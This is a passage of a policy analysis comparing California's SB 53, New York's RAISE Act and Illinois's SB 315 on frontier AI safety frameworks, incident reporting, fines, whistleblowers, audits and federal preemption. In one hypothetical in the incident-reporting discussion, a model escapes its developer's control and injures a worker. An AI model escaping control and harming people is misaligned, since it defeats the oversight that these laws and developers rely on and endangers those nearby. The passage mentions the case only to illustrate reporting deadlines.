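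This argument is correct about the documents. A large developer that has obeyed SB 53 since January 2026 already has a framework, transparency reports and a way of summarizing its internal risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that companies will have had a year of practice under California's law before New York's takes effect. For the framework, they will mostly need to add detail where California lets them be brief.

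The argument is weaker on incident reporting. Suppose a company learns on June 1 that a model escaped its control and injured a worker. It has until June 16 to report this to California but only until June 4 to report it to New York. New York's office could then pass the report to California, which might learn of the accident up to 12 days earlier than its own law requires. The benefit is limited because both laws normally require an injury and so cover few incidents.

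Comparing the amended law to a veto understates the effect of adding a second enforcer. For a company that breaks its framework three times, New York's law raises the maximum total fine from $3 million under California's SB 53 alone to $10 million under both laws, which is still small for the largest laboratories. The added chance of a lawsuit may matter more than the fines, because a company can no longer rely on one attorney general being too busy or too cautious to sue, especially as California's attorney general has brought no public case under SB 53's penalty clause.

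Through registration, New York learns which companies consider themselves large frontier developers and who owns the private ones, while California gets no such list. New York's regulator can also ask for more information by rule, whereas California would normally have to pass a new law. Gluck observes that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general revise the law's definitions, but the final version only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office can't change the definitions in its law either.

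A law that copies SB 53 also serves as a backup. If California's legislature repealed or weakened SB 53, New York would still require a framework and incident reports from the largest developers, so they now have less to gain from lobbying for repeal in California. If a court struck down SB 53, New York's law would remain in place unless someone challenged it too.

New York's law could serve as a backup if a court struck down California's SB 53, but that depends on the reason for the ruling. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no express requirement that a model be connected to California. MultiState thinks New York's limit could help the state against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far one state can burden business in others. A court might therefore strike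 down SB 53 on that ground but uphold New York's law. The final text also has a severability clause, so a court that found one part invalid would leave the rest in force.

If a court instead held that a state can't force AI companies to publish their safety plans, the reasoning would apply equally to New York's law. A ruling from a federal appeals court in California would not bind courts in New York, but it would encourage the companies to sue there. Having a copy of California's law in New York protects against problems specific to California, but hardly at all against Congress overriding state laws on frontier AI, which would probably remove both laws at once.

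The redline would have provided the second enforcer and most of this insurance, but little else. The redundancy argument was therefore nearly right about the redline, although it went too far in claiming "little difference" from a veto. The argument applies only partly to the final text, because the negotiators concentrated their additions on reporting and oversight, where the redline would have added least.

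### Whistleblowers and what else California has

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, while New York's final text does not address retaliation. The omission matters because both laws depend on what companies disclose about themselves. If a company skips a test that its framework promises, the employee who was supposed to run it may be the only person who can tell the state.

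As Gluck summarizes it, California's rule protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general or certain other authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A developer can't use a contract or policy to stop them. It must also tell them about their rights, give them an anonymous way to report problems inside the company, and update them monthly on its response.

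The New York legislature, not the governor, created this gap by removing a similar section before it passed the June bill. Bores told MultiState that "most (if not all)" of the conduct in that section was already covered by the state's Labor Law. He has a good case on retaliation, because section 740 of that law protects people who report conduct that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it isn't limited to safety staff. An engineer who worked on a model's coding skills and noticed that it could help with weapons would be protected under section 740, but might not be covered in California.

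The general law doesn't require an anonymous internal channel or monthly updates, and an employee normally has to try to tell the employer before going to a public body. The amendments may also have made it harder to defend a report about an unreasonably dangerous release. Such a release would have violated the act under the June bill but may be lawful under the final text, so the employee would have to justify the report by the danger to the public instead.

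In practice, the gap is narrower than it looks in the table. MultiState notes that most of the major AI developers are in California, where SB 53 protects their safety staff directly. A company that has built an anonymous reporting channel for employees in San Francisco can easily open it to those in New York, although New York doesn't require it to.

SB 53 also set up CalCompute, a public computing cloud, which New York left out, but New York already had Empire AI, for which a 2025 budget bill provided $90 million in capital grants. California also encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models. New York's law doesn't, but California has no penalty for companies that choose not to report them.

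### Illinois and the ceiling

The anonymous prediction that California's SB 53 would become a ceiling proved wrong within about ten days, when New York agreed on a version that went further. Illinois went further than New York in 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's final text, though some of its duties start a year later.

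The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit. From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. A company that newly crosses the revenue threshold has 90 days before the duty begins. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it, with redactions, and send a copy to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the California and New York laws contain nothing comparable.

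Illinois also has a whistleblower section close to California's, including the anonymous channel and monthly updates. Incident reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, much as they would have under New York's June bill. New York's attorney general now sees a report only if DFS forwards it. Illinois requires companies to renew their registration every year instead of every two.

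New York's law is stronger than Illinois's on some points. Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, a year after New York's. It requires companies to describe how they "approach" the ten subjects, as California does, but omits the words "in detail". Illinois also gives the work to an existing agency instead of a dedicated office, and the law's main provisions contain no general rulemaking clause. During 2027, New York will have the more demanding rules on safety plans. Once the audits begin, Illinois will have the stronger law overall, because an outsider with access to internal documents can catch failures that a more detailed public document would not reveal. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* had already described Illinois's bill as the strongest in the country, as Gounardes described New York's.

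The audits share a limit with New York's law, because a company with a weak framework can still follow it perfectly. The auditor checks whether a company has done what the act and the company's framework require. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". The audits could still help New York. A company would probably have one framework for all three states, so if a published audit found that the company had broken it, New York's attorney general could use the finding to seek a fine.

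New York's legislature dropped a similar audit requirement before passing the bill, although the *Show Your Work* article says the state had "initially passed" one. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores said the requirement was dropped because the AI companies he consulted refused to accept audits. By the following summer, at least one of them had changed its position. OpenAI wrote in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, that the audits were even more significant than the law's disclosure rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode was "pleasantly surprised" by the company's support, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

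Illinois also copied several of New York's additions to SB 53, including the 72-hour deadline with the reasonable-belief trigger, fines of $1 million and $3 million, and registration paid for by developers. Its penalty clause repeats New York's undefined term "large frontier model", so the drafters clearly worked from New York's text. This further weakens the redundancy argument, since New York's changes influenced Illinois's law before they took effect in New York. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as layers of what appears to be a deliberately coordinated set, with disclosure from California, incident reporting and an oversight office from New York, and audits from Illinois.

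The prediction was more accurate about the law's core than about its supervision. Illinois kept SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, along with its $500 million revenue threshold. It did not bring back the June bill's ban on unsafe releases or its rule on distilled models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are also part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. So far, states have let companies choose their own safety commitments and have competed over how closely to check them.

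The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with required disclosure, on the grounds that detailed rules can't keep up with AI. In December 2025, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology also called the first two laws a starting point, but added that they were "not the finish line". Some legislators are trying to go further. The second RAISE bill in New York would let a court halt a dangerous deployment. In September 2026, Forkast (2026) reported that OpenAI had endorsed SB 813, a California bill that would require independent risk assessments and was then awaiting Newsom's decision.

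Congress could still set a ceiling on state rules. In May 2026, Lehane said that OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice, an approach he calls "reverse federalism" (Bordelon, *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, 2026). As a next step, OpenAI proposes writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

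The effect would depend on which state's terms Congress copied where the state laws differ. A federal law with New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois's audits would set a much higher ceiling than one based on SB 53. A federal law with California's 15-day deadline and no audits would lower the requirements in New York and Illinois. Either version could stop New York from restoring the ban on unsafe releases, even if a later legislature and governor agreed to.
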